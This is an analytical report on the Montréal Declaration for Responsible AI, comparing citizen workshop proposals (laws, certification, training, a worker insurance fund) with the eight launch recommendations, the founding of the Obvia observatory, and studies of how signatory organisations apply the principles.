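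The credits list 18 people, including all nine members of the committee that wrote the draft, so they helped to revise their own work. The nine new names include Abrassart; Nathalie Voarino, who coordinated the interim report; and Marie Martel, a professor of library science who also contributed to it. The team therefore included people who knew the workshop results well. The credits give an academic or research position for everyone and identify nobody as a representative of the participants.

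Abrassart's best-documented recent remarks are about method, though he may have discussed the redrafting elsewhere. In a series of webinars summarised in Nantel's *Participation publique dans les projets d'IA et de numérique* (2025), he called the use of future scenarios "a sort of detour through the future" that helps people plan what to do now. Nantel credits the Declaration's 2025 scenarios with helping participants debate and formulate recommendations, but does not discuss their effect on the principles.

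The organisers had been more definite in June, when they promised that expert committees would develop the participants' contributions and draft recommendations while remaining "faithful to the proposals" from the workshops. Strictly speaking, this promise applied to the recommendations. On the principles, the organisers said only that the autumn workshops would "feed" their thinking.

If the stronger promise is applied to the principles anyway, the drafters kept it fairly well on the main subjects, including all five candidates and the final human decision. They kept it less well on some details, leaving out a general right to refuse AI and adding a limit on blame that no participant is known to have requested. It is unknown whether they rejected the right to refuse or never discussed it.

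## What happened to the measures participants proposed?

In the winter workshops of 2018, participants agreed on 190 measures for Quebec, including a telephone line for reporting discrimination by connected objects and a right of appeal to a human judge. When the Université de Montréal launched the Declaration that December, it announced eight recommendations. Five resemble measures from the winter workshops, two match themes that the organisers chose for the autumn, and one has no known source. Participants proposed laws more often than anything else, but legislation does not appear in any of the eight recommendations.

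### The 190 measures

The organisers sorted the measures into 11 types. They counted how many tables proposed each type, and they also listed the measures for each sector, which gives these totals:

| Type of measure | Tables proposing it (of 45) | Number of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions | 34 | 47 |
| Training | 29 | 36 |
| Institutions and officials | 26 | 32 |
| Evaluation of AI | 18 | 20 |
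| Codes of ethics or conduct | 15 | 15 |
| Participatory mechanisms | 13 | 13 |
| Research programmes | 9 | 9 |
| Digital tools | 6 | 6 |
| Professional frameworks and company procedures | 4 | 4 |
| Incentives | 3 | 4 |
| Public policies and guidelines | 3 | 4 |

The totals for laws and training depend on correcting a mistake in the interim report, where Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable gives two figures for legal provisions in the work sector, 8 and 5, and none for training. The 8 must be for training, because the totals match the organisers' percentages (25% for laws and 19% for training) only with that correction.

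The organisers also write that all the tables agreed on the first three types (laws, training and independent institutions), but their own counts contradict this. About three-quarters of the tables proposed at least one law, but 11 proposed none, 16 proposed no training and 19 proposed no institution. Only one of the nine education tables proposed an institution. All three types came up in every sector, but so did evaluation, codes of conduct, participatory mechanisms and research programmes.

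Many of the proposals were specific. Participants at the tables discussing the courts considered being judged by a human a fundamental right. The Quebec City group that wanted appeals to go to a human judge also wanted defendants to be able to challenge a computer's decision on substance or procedure. A library group discussing preventive arrest wanted to limit public bodies' and companies' access to private conversations on digital platforms.

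Eight of the 12 health tables proposed certifying AI systems and robots. Certification would have several levels and cover transparency, security and whether the tool was suitable. The government or an independent body representing several groups would award it, mainly to products from private companies. One library group, which discussed robots that help older people at home, wanted them certified before they came into use.

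Participants at the smart-city tables proposed regulators with considerable powers. One was a board for connected objects, modelled on Quebec's rental board. It would set the prices of products such as smart refrigerators, help people afford them, and certify that the owner of a product also owned the data. Another was an independent data authority that would let citizens take collective action against abuses and run a public forum where users could discuss products, in the hope that companies would behave better to protect their reputations.

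The most detailed plan for workers came from the table of researchers and experts on work. On their front page, dated 18 February 2020, they announced a $2 billion digital insurance fund to help people retrain and adapt. They modelled the fund on Quebec's parental insurance plan, which they suggested might also inspire a minimum income. Productivity gains from AI would pay for the fund, but someone at the table asked on a sticky note whether those gains could pay for the transition if companies avoided tax. On the same front page, the table also promised $10 billion over five years for digital literacy, support for cooperatives of self-employed workers, and an agreement with colleges and universities to update their courses faster.

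The groups wrote these proposals quickly, as first ideas, and the organisers planned to consider later how to carry them out. It is therefore fairer to judge the final recommendations by whether they kept the participants' aims than by whether they included every proposed price board and telephone line.

### Where the eight recommendations came from

| Recommendation at the launch | What it calls for | Closest known source |
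|---|---|---|
| Independent citizen scrutiny and consultation | An organisation to study the uses and social effects of AI and digital technology | Winter workshops: institutions (26 tables) and participatory mechanisms (13) |
| Audit and certification | A coherent policy for auditing and certifying AI systems | Winter workshops: evaluation of AI (18 tables) |
| Empowerment and automation | Education that helps citizens understand digital technology and think critically about it | Winter workshops: training (29 tables) |
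| Education and ethics | More ethics and a wider range of disciplines in the education of people involved in designing, developing and using AI | Winter workshops, in part: training for professionals |
| Inclusive development | A strategy to prevent bias and discrimination | Winter workshops: rewards for companies whose AI does not exclude minorities |
| Protection of democracy | Strategies against political manipulation and political profiling | Autumn theme |
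| International development | A "non-predatory" model that includes poorer countries without abusing them | None known |
| Environmental footprint | A joint public and private strategy for environmentally sustainable AI | Autumn theme, following concerns raised in winter |

The recommendation on audit and certification most clearly matches the participants' proposals, which included these measures in every sector. The recommendation on citizens' education is also close to what they wanted. Its heading, "Empowerment and automation", may contain a translation error, since the text doesn't mention automation and the French word *autonomisation* means empowerment.

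The recommendation on ethics education matches participants' proposals less closely. Participants mostly wanted training for the public and for professionals who would use AI, such as teachers. One table proposed accrediting people in each school to introduce AI gradually. The recommendation also covers the people who design and develop AI. Participants called for research in philosophy, the social sciences and bioethics, which may have contributed to the recommendation's emphasis on bringing disciplines together.

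For the autumn, the organisers had announced five themes that the winter scenarios had barely touched:

- the environment
- democracy, propaganda and the media
- security and integrity, including autonomous weapons and cyberattacks
- arts and culture
- predictive justice, meaning the use of algorithms to predict court decisions

The first two became recommendations. When the organisers introduced the democracy theme in June, they mentioned the use of people's data for political ends and chatbots that spread false news during elections. The final recommendation deals with much the same problems. Participants may have developed the solutions in the autumn, but they were working on problems the organisers had already chosen.

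The other three themes have no recommendation of their own in the launch list, even though one of them, arts and culture, had been discussed. The Montréal Declaration's list of activities includes a September 2018 meeting where organisations representing publishers, poets, directors and performers discussed AI in their field.

International development was not an autumn theme, and no known winter proposal was about it. The topic could have come from the workshops the organisers held in Europe, the international debates on AI ethics they followed, or the drafters.

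### What happened to laws and help for workers?

The eight recommendations presented at launch were a summary. Dilhac told members of parliament in May 2019 that there were 35 policy recommendations in all (Chambre des communes, *Evidence*, 2019), so a proposal missing from the launch list may appear in the full set. The list still shows what the university chose to emphasise when it presented the Declaration to the public.

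At the launch, the university called for policies, strategies, education and a new organisation. Some of these could require legislation. A certification policy, for example, would need a law to stop companies from selling uncertified health robots, but the summary doesn't say whether certification should be compulsory.

Some of the participants' legal proposals reappeared as articles of the Declaration, including human control of final decisions and open code for public algorithms. The articles lack the force they would have had as laws, since a voluntary declaration can't, for example, give a defendant a right of appeal.

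The project's leaders did not oppose legislation. Bengio explained in The Conversation's *The Montréal Declaration* that the principles were meant to be the basis for new rules. Dilhac told parliament that the Declaration should guide lawmakers, and called for laws on data use and on how far education should rely on robots. He warned that it would be rather late to legislate once robots were in schools.

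When asked whether regulation should protect social stability as companies automated work, Dilhac said that steering social change through laws was very difficult. He regretted that companies would replace people with algorithms, but thought that putting more pressure on them was not the best response. He wanted the government to help people learn new skills instead.

This may help explain the most noticeable gap in the launch list, the lack of a clear counterpart to social transition. In June the organisers had named it as one of three priority areas for their recommendations, along with digital literacy and diversity and inclusion, which both have clear counterparts among the eight. Social transition is missing even though about 50 elected officials and employees from different unions met in October to discuss how AI would change work. The list also leaves out the insurance fund and another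 workshop proposal, to subsidise companies that help employees whose work AI takes over.

Training covers only part of what participants at the table on work wanted. A warehouse worker who loses her job may need retraining, but she also needs an income while she retrains. The insurance fund was a way to provide that income and to make the companies that gained from automation pay for it.

In June the organisers had said that strict laws might conflict with the need to support innovative, fast-growing companies that could make the country more prosperous. They therefore saw a drawback in the legal measures that participants favoured, but there is no evidence that this concern decided what went into the launch list.

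### The observatory

Quebec soon had an organisation much like the one proposed in the first recommendation, but planning for it began before the recommendation was made. On 27 March 2018, while the citizen workshops were still under way, the Fonds de recherche du Québec and the Université de Montréal held a meeting to plan an observatory on the social effects of AI. Nearly 100 people from universities, government, civil society and the AI sector attended, according to the Government of Québec's *Québec lays the groundwork for a world observatory on the social impacts* (2018).

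A call for proposals followed in May (Université Laval, *L'Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique*, 2018). Quebec's chief scientist announced the result on 3 December, the day before the Declaration's launch, so the new observatory can't have been a response to the published recommendation. The drafters may have recommended it knowing that it was coming. Lyse Langlois, the observatory's director, was on the Declaration's scientific team.

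The observatory and the Declaration were connected from the start, since the planning meeting followed up on the November 2017 forum and built on the Declaration work. In Université Laval's *Phare de réflexion sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), Langlois said the Declaration would guide the observatory's thinking and research. The observatory received $7.5 million over five years and brought together nearly 160 researchers.

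CIRANO (2018), a research centre in Montreal, lists the observatory's tasks as research, monitoring, training, public consultation, and recommendations on policy and law. These tasks cover much of what participants had asked for, and public consultation could give citizens a continuing role. But the observatory advises, whereas the smart-city tables had wanted bodies that could set prices or deal with complaints. It is also mainly a network of academics. Now called Obvia, it has more than 240 researchers and is still funded by the Fonds de recherche du Québec, according to Obvia's *The International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies*.

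### Did the Declaration change what organisations do?

Organisations can also sign the Declaration, and 306 have done so, according to Déclaration de Montréal's *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*. They include a school of information science in Morocco and Quebec's professional order of human resources advisers. Signing is a public commitment, but the number of signatures doesn't show whether the signatories build or use AI differently.

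For *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, Bretel (2023), a doctoral student in AI ethics, spent about three months at Mila studying the Declaration's effect on organisations involved with AI, especially in Quebec. He contacted nearly 150 signatories, interviewed about ten, and searched company websites and documents. He asked the interviewees why they had signed, how they put the principle of responsibility into practice, and what they thought of the other principles.

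The respondents included investment funds, software companies, start-ups, artists and centres that help people in difficulty. Some had signed after thinking about ethics in their work. Others had been through harassment, identity theft or plagiarism and felt a greater need for ethical rules. Many signatories had little to do with computing and treated the Declaration as a general code of ethics.

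The organisations also understood responsibility in very different ways. One company accepted responsibility for the results of its software, which could end up in driverless cars or medical robots. An organisation in the social economy relied on collective decisions, with one vote per person regardless of how much each had invested. At a third, engineers delegated responsibility to an ethicist who followed the project from design to sale. This arrangement may bring in useful expertise, but it could also let engineers treat the consequences of their work as someone else's responsibility.

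Bretel concluded that organisations were interested in responsibility but were still working out the ethical and legal problems they faced. Many used "responsibility" simply to mean ethics, and he called for a more precise definition. He saw no need to update the Declaration's concepts, even for generative AI, though its recommendations might need changes.

The study gives little evidence that the Declaration changed anyone's behaviour. Bretel describes what the respondents did or believed, but he doesn't compare them with organisations that had not signed, or with their practices before they signed. The few who agreed to an interview may also have cared more about ethics than the rest. The study was not fully independent, since Dilhac co-supervised it and the Université de Montréal helped fund it.

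One interview is directly relevant to the missing laws. The respondent said ethics can act faster than law but has less power to compel. They said organisations were relying on ethicists to regulate new technology for longer and longer because this was cheaper and more flexible. A lawyer close to the organisation was angry about this and thought regulating AI was a job for lawyers. Most of the workshop tables had also wanted laws, though often alongside training and codes of conduct.

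More recent efforts have focused on turning the principles into working methods. One talk at an industry event in June 2024 was about putting the Declaration into practice, according to *Action IA* (2024), a summary that the participants wrote together. The observatory, Obvia, has since produced the *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (2025), a questionnaire based on the Declaration's principles. In one question, organisations rate from "a lot" to "no" whether their system could encourage people to use it inappropriately, for instance by becoming dependent on it. They then suggest ways to reduce the risk.

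A developer who had never considered dependency might well change a product after answering that question. But the organisation assesses its own system, whereas participants at the health tables had wanted the government or an independent body to do this.
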